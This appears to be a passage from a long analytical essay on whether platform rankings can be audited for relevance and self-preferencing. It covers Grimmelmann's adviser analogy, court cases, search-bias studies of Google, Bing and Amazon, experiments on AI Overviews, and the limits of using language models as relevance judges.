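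In *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al* (Southern District of New York, 2014), eight New York writers and video producers sought $16 million from the Chinese search engine Baidu for leaving their pro-democracy work out of its results. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the case in March 2014, in an opinion that cited Volokh and Falk's paper twelve times, by Mayer Brown's count. He saw "a strong argument" that the First Amendment protects search results from most, if not all, civil liability and regulation, but he ruled more narrowly that it protected Baidu's results "at least in the circumstances presented here".

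Those circumstances had little to do with relevance. As Goldman (2014) points out in *Of Course the First Amendment Protects Baidu's Search Engine*, the plaintiffs acknowledged that Baidu had exercised editorial judgment. They complained that it had excluded their work because of its politics, and Furman held that Baidu was entitled to choose "which political ideas to promote". A person searching for China's democracy movement might have found the missing pages highly relevant, and the plaintiffs would still have lost. *Zhang* therefore supports a right to depart from relevance, but that right doesn't imply that there is no fact about what is relevant.

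### An adviser who gives bad advice on purpose

Grimmelmann agrees with Google that there is usually no objectively correct ranking, but he doesn't think this settles the matter. He distinguishes opinions that express a taste, which can't be true or false, from opinions that express a belief about something that will turn out one way or the other. A critic who calls Rick Moody "the worst writer of his generation" is expressing a taste, while a forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny is expressing a belief.

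Grimmelmann treats a search ranking as a forecast about other people's tastes. Google can predict that someone who searches for Moody will want to read the review without agreeing with the critic. The forecast is difficult because users differ. Most people who search for "founding farmers" may want the restaurant of that name, but a few want a *Paris Review* blog post with the same title. Grimmelmann thinks users vary so much that a court will generally be unable to conclude that a ranking is wrong.

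He compares a search engine to an adviser, who may be mistaken but shouldn't recommend an option she privately thinks is worse. In his view, a ranking is dishonest when the engine "returns results other than the ones it believes users will find the most relevant". *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014), his blog post about the article, describes such an engine as "deliberately underplaying its hand".

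The law of fraud and defamation supports the idea that a statement of opinion can be false. The Supreme Court said in 1990 that "I think Jones lied" can be false in two ways, either because Jones told the truth or because the speaker doesn't think he lied. An English judge wrote a century earlier that what someone believes is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". Courts have also allowed some lawsuits against credit rating agencies that allegedly issued ratings they didn't believe, even though proving a rating objectively wrong is difficult or impossible.

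Suppose the kettle shop estimates how many buyers of each kettle will be satisfied, and an auditor later surveys the buyers. The shop lists the house kettle first in every case.

| Case | Shop's estimate: House | Shop's estimate: Alder | Survey: House | Survey: Alder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 84% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Dishonest list | 76% | 82% | 74% | 82% |
| Dishonest list, lucky result | 76% | 82% | 83% | 80% |

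The auditor's survey gives the same numbers for the honest mistake and the dishonest list, so it can't be used to distinguish them. An auditor who relied on it would also clear the shop that was merely lucky. An auditor who used the shop's own estimates would classify all three cases correctly, even if the survey were worthless.

Grimmelmann's approach replaces the auditor's outside measure with the platform's internal one. Instead of assuming that stars measure relevance, the auditor has to assume that the shop's estimates record what it believed when it made the list. The shop can't easily complain that its own estimates measure the wrong thing.

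A platform can still say that it had reasons to overrule its algorithm's results. When Google discovered that someone had bought thousands of links to the retailer J.C. Penney's website, it manually moved the site from first place to 68th for "living room furniture", overriding a ranking that it believed the links had inflated. Grimmelmann sees no important difference between a manual change and an automatic one, as long as the purpose is relevance. By this standard, Google treated Search King honestly if it thought that selling links distorted its results, and dishonestly if it wanted to hurt a competitor. The court's reasoning did not require it to determine Google's motive.

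A platform with a poor measure of relevance passes this test if it sincerely believes in the measure. One that avoids measuring relevance is less likely to pass, because Grimmelmann also counts reckless disregard for relevance as dishonesty. The greater difficulty is getting evidence. He admits that the necessary facts are usually "closely guarded secrets" and that only a regulator with the power to demand documents may be able to get them, so the result depends largely on what the platform's own records contain.

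Other scholars questioned how far the duty of loyalty should extend. Tushnet's (2013) notes from a conference session with Frank Pasquale as discussant include a question about whether the review site Yelp would owe its users the same duty. According to the notes, Grimmelmann agreed that a change Google made in August 2012 had thwarted users' intentions. He thought the change would pass his test because of the influence of copyright law, but called this a hard point.

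### Relevance as a factual defence

If a regulator asks the kettle shop why its own kettle comes first, the answer "because it's the most relevant" explains the ranking only if it could have been false. Grimmelmann points out that if a search engine's own decision makes a result relevant, then its top result for "dingo" is the most relevant one even if it has nothing to do with dingos. The random shuffle of kettles would be in order of relevance too. A shop that takes this view may keep its legal protection, but it can't use relevance to explain its ranking.

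Lawyers can reasonably argue both points in the alternative. Volokh and Falk say it is contested whether Google puts its own specialized results ahead of competitors', and argue that it has the right to do so either way. But Google's right to favour its own results is not evidence that users want them.

The more precisely a platform states its relevance claim, the more of it can be tested. Grimmelmann notes that nobody can verify one shopper's preference between two brands, but a survey can verify that four out of five shoppers prefer one of them. "The house kettle is charming" is a matter of taste, but "most people who type 'kettle' would choose it over Alder" is a prediction that an experiment could refute. If the shop says it believes that prediction, the statement is false if its own research convinced it of the opposite. If it says it considered only relevance, that is false if its formula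 includes profit margin.

Amit Singhal, the head of Google's ranking team, made this last kind of claim when he wrote that its algorithms "rank results based only on what the most relevant answers are". Grimmelmann argues that Google may choose its own criteria for quality, but that if it says it tried to maximize quality when it didn't, it makes a false statement of fact. To avoid this, Google would have to disclose what else affects the ranking, and would then no longer be claiming to rank by relevance alone.

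The factual defence has worked for Google at least once. In January 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission closed its investigation into whether Google had biased its search results towards its own services. It concluded that Google had made the disputed changes mainly to improve its results, and that any harm to competitors was incidental. To reach this conclusion, the Commission had to treat Google's purpose as a fact that evidence could establish.

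### What *Moody v. NetChoice* decided

The leading recent decision is *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies could remove or arrange users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association, had challenged each law as a whole rather than particular applications of it. The Court ruled that the lower courts had not analysed these challenges properly and sent both cases back without a final judgment on either law.

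The majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own content rules, even if it uses an algorithm to do so. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that the Court analysed only Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. AEI's *The Supreme Court's Rebuke of Government Manipulation of the Marketplace of Ideas* explains that the Court left the lower courts to work out whether the laws also covered other services, including online marketplaces such as Etsy. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online Platform Company Activities as Protected Expression* stresses that governments may still regulate protected ranking if they have a valid interest, though the states' wish to balance the range of views online did not qualify.

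The Court said it was not addressing algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, "giving them the content they appear to want", without applying independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett separately raised the question of companies that leave it to an artificial intelligence tool to determine what is hateful. In *Speech Certainty*, Austin and Levy (2025) report that a growing number of scholars also question whether the output of machine learning is speech at all, and they propose a way to decide which output is.

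A shop that says it lists kettles purely by what shoppers want comes close to describing the kind of algorithm that the Court left out of its ruling. The shop would have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection if it said it also applied its own views about which products deserve attention, but then it would be admitting that the order doesn't depend only on relevance to the user.

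## The case for measuring relevance from outside, with judges, surveys and experiments

If a shop says it ranks kettles by what shoppers want, outsiders can investigate that claim. An auditor can ask shoppers which of two kettles they would rather have, pay judges to grade the listings, or change the page for half of the visitors and compare how the two groups behave. Defenders of these measures accept that all of them contain errors. They argue that an auditor can find out how large the errors are and whom they favour, and that a measure with known errors can be good enough to test a ranking.

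### Judges who disagree

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have used human judges since the 1960s. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, the test collection, which is a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and trained assessors' judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. Any search system can then run the queries, and a formula uses these judgments to score its results.

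Suppose a judge grades the five kettles from 0 (useless) to 3 (ideal) for someone who types "kettle". She gives Alder 3, House and Birch 2, Cedar 1 and Damson 0. One common formula, discounted cumulative gain, divides each grade by log₂(place + 1), so that a good item counts for less the lower it stands. The shop's order (House, Alder, Birch, Cedar, Damson) gets

2/1 + 3/1.58 + 2/2 + 1/2.32 + 0 = 5.32.

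The best order, with Alder first, gets 5.69, so the shop scores 5.32/5.69, or about 0.94. If a second judge gives House 3 and Alder 2, the same list scores a perfect 1. The judges disagree only about whether the shop's own kettle deserves first place, which is what auditors testing for self-preferencing need to know.

Ellen Voorhees, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, studied such disagreements in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). Three assessors judged the same documents for almost 50 topics. Any two assessors agreed on only 42–49% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. Voorhees then ranked 33 search systems using different combinations of the assessors' labels. The resulting rankings had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.94, which means that two rankings typically differed on the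 order of only 3% of the pairs of systems.

Comparisons between systems stay stable because each score is an average over many queries, and because a judge who is strict about a document is equally strict towards every system that found it. A different judge is especially unlikely to reverse large differences. Rezk and colleagues compared a word-matching ranker with a neural one that also considers meaning. For the query "famous doctor", the first scored 0.09 and the second 1 on the normalized scale used above. One of the researchers did all the judging, but a second judge would have had to disagree with her about nearly everything to reverse that result.

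Voorhees's finding is less reassuring if the judges' errors favour one side. Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 comparisons between the house kettle and a rival, and the rival is really the better answer in 60% of them. Judges who pick the wrong kettle 30% of the time, whichever kettle that is, will choose the rival in

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%

of comparisons. The majority is smaller than it should be, but the verdict is right. Now suppose that other judges recognize the house brand and wrongly prefer it in a quarter of the cases where the rival is better, but make no other mistakes. They choose the house kettle in

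0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%

of comparisons. These judges make half as many mistakes as the others and still reach the wrong verdict, and collecting more comparisons would only make the auditor more confident in it.

Voorhees's assessors didn't know which system had found a document, so they couldn't favour one. People judging products such as kettles can usually see the brand, so they may favour one. Trust in the platform can also bias judges. Rezk and colleagues invited 21 people to inspect search results, including a ranking that the researchers had manipulated. The neural ranker seemed so competent that participants looked at its results less critically and missed manipulations.

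### Checking the measure before using it

Psychologists have a similar problem with intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl used the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They proposed working out what else should be true if it does, and then checking whether those things are true. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this approach to computer systems that score people for things such as the risk of reoffending. They argued that many complaints about unfair algorithms are really about a mismatch between a quantity and the way it is measured.

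An auditor can test a relevance measure by checking whether it agrees with other measures that work differently. For a kettle, comparing star ratings from two shops is a weak test, because both sets of ratings come from people who chose to buy it. A better test is to compare star ratings with grades from judges who have never bought one, since the two measures are unlikely to share the same flaw.

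Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out in 1959 that agreement between measures of the same thing isn't enough, because a measure should also differ from measures of other things. Suppose judges and shoppers separately rate how relevant each kettle is and how attractive its photograph is. If the judges' relevance ratings correlate 0.6 with the shoppers' relevance ratings, and only 0.3 with the judges' own ratings of the photographs, the two groups seem to mean much the same thing by relevance. If the figures are reversed, the judges' relevance ratings mostly reflect how attractive they find the photographs.

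A good measure should also predict what people do later. If judges grade kettles in January, shoppers who receive the highly graded ones in February should return them less often and be more willing to recommend them in June. Sales are a less useful outcome because the ranking affects them.

Finally, the measure shouldn't react to irrelevant features. An auditor could show half of the judges the shop's own-brand kettle under an invented brand name. If the real name raises the average grade by 0.3, she knows how much the judges favour the brand, and she can hide the name from then on. The shop might object that shoppers have a good reason to trust its brand, such as an easy returns policy. This is an argument about what relevance should include, and the auditor can test part of it by asking people who have returned a kettle whether returning it was easy.

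None of these checks removes Duhem's problem, as Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged, but each successful check makes it harder to blame the measure. If Alder does better than the house kettle with judges, with shoppers and on return rates, a shop that rejects the result has to explain why three measures with different weaknesses are wrong in the same direction.

### Rival search engines as judges

In January 2011, Ben Edelman and Ben Lockwood published a study that used rival search engines' results to measure relevance. In August 2010, they ran 32 short queries, such as "email", "maps" and "video", on Google, Yahoo, Bing, Ask and AOL. If Google lists Gmail first for "email" because it is the best answer, engines that don't own Gmail should often list it first too.

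Google put one of its own pages first for 11 of the 32 queries. Yahoo, Bing and Ask put a Google page first in 14 of their 96 searches. (AOL used Google's results, so the researchers left it out.) The odds of a Google page coming first were therefore about three times as high on Google:

(11/21) ÷ (14/82) ≈ 3.1.

A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Across the whole first page, however, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, which chance could easily explain. Yahoo also favoured its own pages, more clearly than Google did on the first page as a whole.

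Joshua Wright, a law professor at George Mason University, argued in *Investigating Search Bias* (2011) that 32 queries can't show how common bias is, especially as Edelman and Lockwood had picked them because they were likely to return Google's own content. He also objected to their measure, because he thought that search engines compete by being different and that Google's users probably like Google's services. Danny Sullivan similarly wrote in Search Engine Land's *Google “Favors” Itself Only 19% Of The Time* that Google simply has a different opinion from Bing.

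Wright is correct about how common the practice is. The choice of queries is less of a problem if the question is whether Google ever favours itself, since the obvious queries to test are those where Google has a service to promote.

He then repeated the test in the summer of 2011 on Google, Bing and Blekko, a small independent search engine with no stake in Google's or Microsoft's services. *Extending & Rebutting Edelman & Lockwood on Search Bias* (2011) gives the results for the original 32 queries, and *How Much Search Bias Is There?* (2011) gives the results for 1,000 random queries that AOL had released in 2006.

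| How often the engine put its owner's content first when no other engine did | 32 chosen queries | 1,000 random queries |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 21.9% | 6.7% |
| Bing | 15.6% | 14.3% |

Wright concluded that Bing was more biased than Google. This is true of the random queries, but on the chosen ones Google put its own content first without a rival agreeing seven times, and Bing did so five times. He based his conclusion about the chosen queries partly on the whole first page, where own content that neither rival listed made up 7.9% of the cases for Google and 13.2% for Bing. He also considered how often rivals agreed. Another engine put the same Google content first for seven more queries, while neither Google nor Blekko ever put Microsoft content first.

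Wright's use of agreement is harder to defend, because he interpreted both agreement and disagreement in Google's favor, so no result could have counted as bias. For the chosen queries, at least one rival agreed with Google's placement of its own content in the top three more than 70% of the time, and he took this as evidence that the content was relevant. For the random queries, he found that rivals were unlikely to rank Google's content similarly, and he took this as evidence of healthy competition between different products.

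Edelman, in *Revisiting Search Bias at Google*, answered that AOL's logs were full of odd searches, such as "dog who urinate on everything", whereas a search engine that favours its own pages for short, popular queries affects many people. He also conceded a weakness in using competitors' consensus as the standard. It would be reasonable if Google had half of the market and five competitors had a tenth each, but the market beyond Google, Bing and Yahoo consisted of companies like Blekko, with far less than 1% each.

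The yardstick also fails the check for irrelevant features. Microsoft gains from ranking Google's pages low on Bing, so Bing's disagreement with Google may reflect Microsoft's interest instead of the pages' relevance. Blekko doesn't have this problem, but as a single small engine it may be worse at finding relevant pages.

Wright also argued that if Bing, which lacked Google's market power, did the same thing, there must be an efficient reason for it. Edelman replied that competition law treats a dominant company differently. Bing's behaviour is little evidence either way about relevance, since both companies may put their own services first because those services are excellent or because they want people to use them.

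According to The Intercept's *From Google Payroll to Government and Back to Google Again* (2016), Google helped fund Wright's academic research before he joined the Federal Trade Commission. The funding is a reason to check his numbers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Edelman and Lockwood's best evidence came from clicks rather than from rival engines. The first result usually got 72% of clicks, but when people searched Google for "email", Gmail got 29% from first place and Yahoo Mail got 54% from second. Wright responded that Yahoo Mail evidently still had access to users. That may be a good answer to an antitrust complaint, but in giving it Wright concedes that most people who clicked wanted the second result. However, "email" was the only Google query for which Edelman and Lockwood found a reversal that was both large and stable.

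### Changing the page and counting clicks

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) pointed out in defence of Google that people who search for a restaurant may prefer Google's map to its competitors' pages. Google funds ICLE, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *FTC Tech Hearings Stacked With Google-funded Speakers*. An experiment can test directly whether people prefer the map by showing different people different results.

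Michael Luca of Harvard Business School, Tim Wu of Columbia Law School and a team of data scientists from the review site Yelp ran such an experiment in 2015. They studied the box with a map that Google displays above its ordinary results for local searches. Google filled this box with its own content about businesses. According to The Register's *Google harms consumers and strangles the open web, says study*, they produced an alternative with a browser plug-in that secretly added a list of sites, including Yelp, TripAdvisor and Zocdoc, to the user's query, so that Google's search engine looked for the best pages on those sites.

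According to the abstract that beSpacific reproduces, users were 45% more likely to engage with the map results when they came from Google's ordinary ranking. The experiment tested the two versions on 2,690 people. If the groups were equal in size, then even if only 10% of one group had clicked, a 45% increase would put the other at 14.5%. That difference is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

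The design also answers part of the platforms' complaint about outside measures. Google's own algorithm picked the alternative results, so Google could not simply say that the researchers misjudged relevance. But the researchers chose the sites, and one of them was Yelp, which competes with Google in local search, had complained to regulators about Google, and had paid Wu for his work. ICLE's *A Critical Assessment of the Latest Charge of Google’s Anticompetitive Bias* adds that Luca was a consultant for Yelp, and calls the study's methods questionable and its economics bad.

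A more specific objection is that a click may not mean the result was better. Suppose one box shows a restaurant's address and opening hours, while the other only links to a page with that information. The second box will get more clicks from people who just want to know whether the restaurant is open, even though the first serves them better. Well-known names such as TripAdvisor may also attract clicks whatever is on the page. The 45% figure shows that people were more inclined to click on the alternative. To show that it was more relevant, the researchers would need further evidence, such as whether people found what they wanted and how quickly.

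### Clicks against stated preferences

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what people click on with what they say they want. They recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected tweets from each person's algorithmic feed, which Twitter designed to increase engagement such as likes and replies, and from a feed of the latest tweets by accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets and said whether they wanted to see tweets like them, without being told which feed each came from.

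Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm selected, but they did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger and 46% were hostile towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed. When the researchers ranked tweets by participants' stated preferences instead, anger and hostility fell, but this ranking also tended to remove tweets from people's political opponents, which could reinforce echo chambers.

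A platform could object that the chronological feed isn't a neutral standard, since it contains only posts from accounts the user chose to follow. It could also object to the ratings. Someone might say she wants fewer angry tweets because that sounds respectable, but still enjoy them. Twitter has also changed since 2023. The study therefore shows that this algorithm did worse on politics than its overall ratings suggest, but it doesn't show that stated preferences are the better measure.

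In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, first published in 2022, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modeled how what users watch can differ from what they value. A user in the model has two sets of preferences. One is for whatever is tempting at the moment, and the other is based on whether she thinks something is worth her time. The platform sees only what she watches and can't tell which set led her to watch it.

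A simplified version shows why watching more isn't always a good sign. Suppose a viewer opens a site to watch three videos that she values. After that, each further video has a probability *p* of tempting her, and she leaves as soon as one doesn't. The average number of unwanted videos that she watches is

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p).

If *p* is 0.8, she watches four extra videos, for a total of seven. On another site, she might watch seven videos that she values and leave. The two sites' viewing records look the same on average. If the first site makes its videos more tempting, so that *p* rises to 0.9, the number of unwanted videos rises from four to nine, and a company that measured success by viewing would conclude that it had served her better.

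In the researchers' model, the user's more thoughtful preferences determine whether she goes to the platform at all, so a site that wastes too much of her time may lose her. An auditor can therefore look at decisions people make away from temptation, such as deleting an app or setting a time limit. These are better evidence of whether people value a service than another half-hour of viewing.

A platform could choose either measure and describe it accurately. If it says "We show you what you are most likely to click on", an auditor can use clicks to test that claim. But if it ranks by clicks and calls the results the most relevant or useful, it relies on its own auxiliary assumption that clicks measure usefulness. Its internal measure then needs the same checks as the auditor's. For a search such as "email", a click on the right service is probably a good sign that the result was useful. For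 a late-night video feed, the platform would have to show that people who watch more are also glad afterwards that they did.

Surveys need checking too. A shopper may tell an interviewer that she cares most about a kettle's energy use and then buy the red one because she likes the colour. Both her answer and her purchase are relevant to a shop that wants to help her. An auditor doesn't have to choose between clicks and surveys if they favour the same ranking, but if they conflict, the most defensible conclusion is limited to what the auditor measured. The audit might report, for example, that the algorithm increases clicks on political tweets without showing people more of the ones they say they want.

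### Google's AI Overviews

Google now often places an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above its search results. It counts as a favoured item because Google benefits from keeping people on its own page. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Liz Reid (2025), who runs Google Search, claimed that people "are happier with the experience" and search more, and that the average quality of clicks on websites had increased. She defined a quality click as one where the user doesn't quickly click back.

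Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effects of overviews by paying Americans recruited online to install a Chrome extension, which randomly assigned them to one of three groups for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, hid the overviews for 374, and sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. When it hid an overview, it moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

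Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview averaged 0.38 clicks on outside websites per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 averaged by people who didn't. On searches without an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected, since the extension had nothing to remove. After the two weeks, both groups gave nearly identical ratings, around 4 out of 5, for Google's overall performance, information quality and ease of finding information.

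The April 2026 draft had no results on click quality, but Agarwal and Sen added them in a June revision. They report in ProMarket that they found no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on websites or how often they left immediately. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that in both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the search results, and roughly 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any interaction.

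These figures allow a rough check of the theory that overviews mainly remove worthless clicks. According to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%*, the revised numbers of clicks per search were 0.37 with an overview and 0.62 without, so about 40% of clicks disappeared. If half of those had been visits of under ten seconds, and the overviews didn't affect the remaining visits, the share of such short visits in the group without overviews would have been

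0.6 × 18% + 0.4 × 50% = 31%.

The researchers found about 18%, so the lost clicks seem to have been much like the others. Google would also find it hard to reject the measure, because Reid herself treats quickly clicking back as the sign of a bad click. However, she was comparing all of Google's traffic with the previous year's. Clicks could have improved for some other reason, so the experiment is more direct evidence against her explanation than against the trend. Google has not released the data behind her claim.

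The experiment provides only weak evidence on how often people search. People without overviews made about five fewer searches than the group that saw them, which averaged 98, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard error was 8.57, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more. The experiment therefore neither supports nor rules out Reid's claim that overviews lead people to search more.

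The satisfaction ratings need similar care. In Seufert's podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal acknowledged that people might forget a small convenience by the time they answer a survey two weeks later. He pointed out that the survey detected a large effect in AI Mode, where satisfaction and quality ratings fell by more than a point. That drop shows that participants weren't just giving Google a 4 out of habit, but it doesn't show that the survey could detect a small effect.

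Suppose an overview improved satisfaction by 0.2 points on the searches where it appeared. Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches, so a person's overall rating might rise by only 0.08 points. With about 320 answers in each group and a typical spread of 0.9 points, the margin of error on the difference is around 0.14, so the survey would probably miss it. A larger sample would have helped. The experiment's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), listed a target of about 1,500 people, but 1,065 took part. An auditor could also ask people about a search immediately after they make it.

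The results also may not hold for phones, because participants used Chrome on a desktop computer. The researchers excluded 19 people who worked as search raters for Google, whose searches were unlikely to be typical. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, but it includes a reassuring replication, in which the researchers swapped the two main groups after two weeks and the difference in clicks reversed.

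Equal satisfaction is compatible with the relevance claim, since Google may break a tie in its own favour, as with the equally good medical sites. But it counts against the stronger claim that overviews make people noticeably happier. The difference between the two claims matters to publishers, who lose the visits.

### Language models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so companies and researchers increasingly use language models to label results instead. In 2024, Paul Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft reported that Bing used language models to label relevance on a large scale. They found the labels more accurate than those of outside contract workers, and much cheaper. An auditor with a small budget could use the same method to label hundreds of thousands of results.

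Whether a language model's judgments are good enough depends on what the auditor compares. Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues used a language model to judge 77 sets of search results that research teams had submitted to a 2024 competition. The model ranked the submissions much as human assessors did, and the researchers concluded that it could replace the assessors for this purpose. The result is a version of Voorhees's finding and has the same weakness, since overall agreement may hide errors that favour a particular kind of system.

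Krisztian Balog, Donald Metzler and Zhen Qin reported in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) that language models acting as judges significantly favoured rankers based on language models and had trouble detecting small differences between systems. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz argued against replacing human assessors with language models, citing a submission that was designed to exploit the automatic judge and did much better with it than with people.

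The problem becomes circular if the platform has trained its ranker on labels from a similar model. Thomas and colleagues mention that Bing's new labels helped them to train better rankers, so this is a realistic possibility. Suppose a language model chooses between two kettles and is right 90% of the time. Shop A trains its ranker to copy the model perfectly, so its ranker is also right 90% of the time. Shop B trains its ranker on human labels, and it is right 92% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the model's. If an auditor then uses the language model as the judge, shop A gets 100%. Shop B agrees with the model when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

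0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 84%

of cases. The better ranker loses by 16 points. The auditor has made the same mistake as someone who scores the shuffled kettles by their position on the list, since she is measuring shop A's ranking with the score that produced it.

Using a different company's model may not be enough, because models that learned from similar text can make similar mistakes. Rezk and colleagues note that inserting keywords into a document can raise its score from the neural ranker MonoT5. Marwah Alaofi and colleagues found in 2024 that language models acting as judges could also wrongly label a passage relevant if it contained the words of the query. A seller who filled a kettle's description with search terms might therefore cause both the ranker and the judge to overrate it, and the auditor would see them agree because they had made the same error.

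An auditor can check whether her relevance model overrates the platform's own products more often than others by asking people to label a random sample of the same items without seeing the brand or the model's verdict. The sample should include cases where the platform and the model agree, because they may both be wrong. If she samples 400 of the platform's own products and 400 others, and the model is wrong about one item in ten, the standard error of the difference between the two error rates is about 2 percentage points. She will probably detect the bias with a sample of that size if the model overrates the platform's own products 5 points more often than it overrates others.

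## The case for tests that need no measure of relevance

Checking judges, surveys and language models for bias takes time and money, and a platform can still reject the measure afterwards. Some auditors therefore use invariance tests, which don't require measuring relevance. They look for a factor that should not affect relevance to the user and check whether ranks change with it.

Suppose the kettle shop lists House, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Damson on Monday, and Alder, Birch, Cedar, House and Damson on Tuesday. The kettles, their prices and their delivery times stayed the same overnight, and so did the shoppers and their wishes. Whatever relevance is, each kettle then has the same score *s* on both days. If Monday's list maximizes relevance, then

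s(House) ≥ s(Alder) ≥ s(Birch) ≥ s(Cedar).

If Tuesday's list also maximizes relevance, then s(Cedar) ≥ s(House), and all these inequalities can hold only if the four scores are equal. So unless the four kettles are exactly tied, the shop failed to maximize relevance on at least one of the two days. The auditor can conclude this without using stars, judges or clicks. The argument also works if relevance is a property of the whole list, for instance because shoppers like variety, since two different lists can both be best only if they tie.

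The auditor can't tell from this which day's list was the bad one. The shop might also have learned overnight that it had overrated a kettle, and if it claims only that it tries to rank by relevance, changing the list is consistent with that claim. Real shops also reorder their lists constantly, to run experiments or to rotate merchants, so a single swap is weak evidence. Auditors instead average movements over many searches and compare them with the movements of items that the suspected cause should not affect.

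The test is cleanest when the auditor can create the items, as in the audits that sent employers equivalent applications under names such as Emily and Lakisha. Researchers now run the same test on software that screens job applications. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes work by An and colleagues, who in 2024 changed only the applicant's name in otherwise identical prompts and found that language models made different hiring decisions. They didn't need a measure of applicant quality because they only had to know that a name has no bearing on it. Auditors of shops and booking sites usually can't create the items, so they have to find something that changes without their intervention.

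### Amazon's own brands in October 2023

In September 2023, the European Union named Amazon and five other companies gatekeepers, which a new law forbids from ranking their own products above similar ones from others. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024) tracks Amazon's search results before and after that decision. Every week from late June 2023 to March 2024, Waldfogel ran 100 common searches, such as "AA batteries" and "yoga mat", on 22 of Amazon's national sites. He kept the first three pages of results, about 150 products per search, and collected more than 8 million listings with complete data. Amazon's own brands made up 1.5% of these listings.

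The median rank was 31 for Amazon's own products and 76 for the rest. When Waldfogel held price, star rating, number of ratings, Prime eligibility and sponsorship equal, Amazon's products still ranked 24 places higher on average. He calculated the same figure for 142 other brands that appeared often. Amazon's advantage was among the largest, but Sony, Duracell and Kleenex also had large ones. Amazon has no obvious reason to favour Kleenex, so it seems a popular brand can rank much higher than its price and star rating would predict.

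Amazon's brands may be popular too, so Waldfogel doesn't treat the 24-place advantage as proof of self-preferencing. It may reflect hidden quality, meaning anything users value in a product that the auditor's data leaves out. He relies instead on how the advantage changed over time. It was about 30 places from July 2023, dropped abruptly to about 20 in October, and stayed there until March. Hidden quality could explain the drop only if the hidden quality of Amazon's products had fallen just as abruptly.

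Waldfogel checked several other explanations, some of them in a revised version, *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (2024).

| Possible explanation | What he found |
|---|---|
| Amazon changed how it ranks brands in general | The advantages of Logitech, Samsung, Philips and other common brands stayed about the same |
| Amazon's own products became more expensive | Their prices did not detectably change relative to others |
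| Amazon stopped selling some of its own products | Those it still sold also appeared less often |
| European shoppers' tastes changed | The drop was similar in the United States and elsewhere |

The kettle argument requires the items to be the same before and after. When Waldfogel compared each product with its own earlier rank in the same search, Amazon's products fell by only about two places. The drop is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it is only a fifth of the total change (about a quarter in the revised version). The rest came from Amazon's choice of which products to show on the first three pages.

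The remainder is still relevant to the test. A product that vanishes from the first three pages while still on sale has in effect dropped below about 150th place, so the two-place figure leaves out the products that fell furthest. Among Amazon's own products still on sale, the share that appeared in the results fell from nearly 55% to about 45%, while the share for other products stayed at about 57%. Amazon also didn't remove its own products at random. The number ranked in the top 30 or so fell by about half, while the number ranked lower hardly changed.

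It is less clear that the European law caused the change. The US Federal Trade Commission also sued Amazon in September 2023, partly over its treatment of its own products in search results. In the first version of the study, individual products fell about 2.7 places outside the European Union and only 0.7 inside it, the opposite of what one would expect if Amazon were responding mainly to European law. But the invariance test doesn't depend on the cause, as long as the cause wasn't a change in the products or in what shoppers wanted.

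More seriously, the test doesn't show which ranking was worse for shoppers. Waldfogel acknowledges that Amazon's products may have deserved their earlier places, and that the change may have made shoppers worse off. Amazon could therefore reply that it ranked by relevance until regulators pressed it to stop.

This reply would defend the summer 2023 ranking by implying that the later one was worse for customers. But in March 2024, when the later ranking was in use, Amazon told the European Union that its ranking was unbiased and designed to "facilitate the best possible customer choice", whether or not Amazon was the seller. Amazon can't consistently claim both. As Waldfogel points out, if the ranking was unbiased in March 2024 and had been more favourable to Amazon's products before, then Amazon was self-preferencing before.

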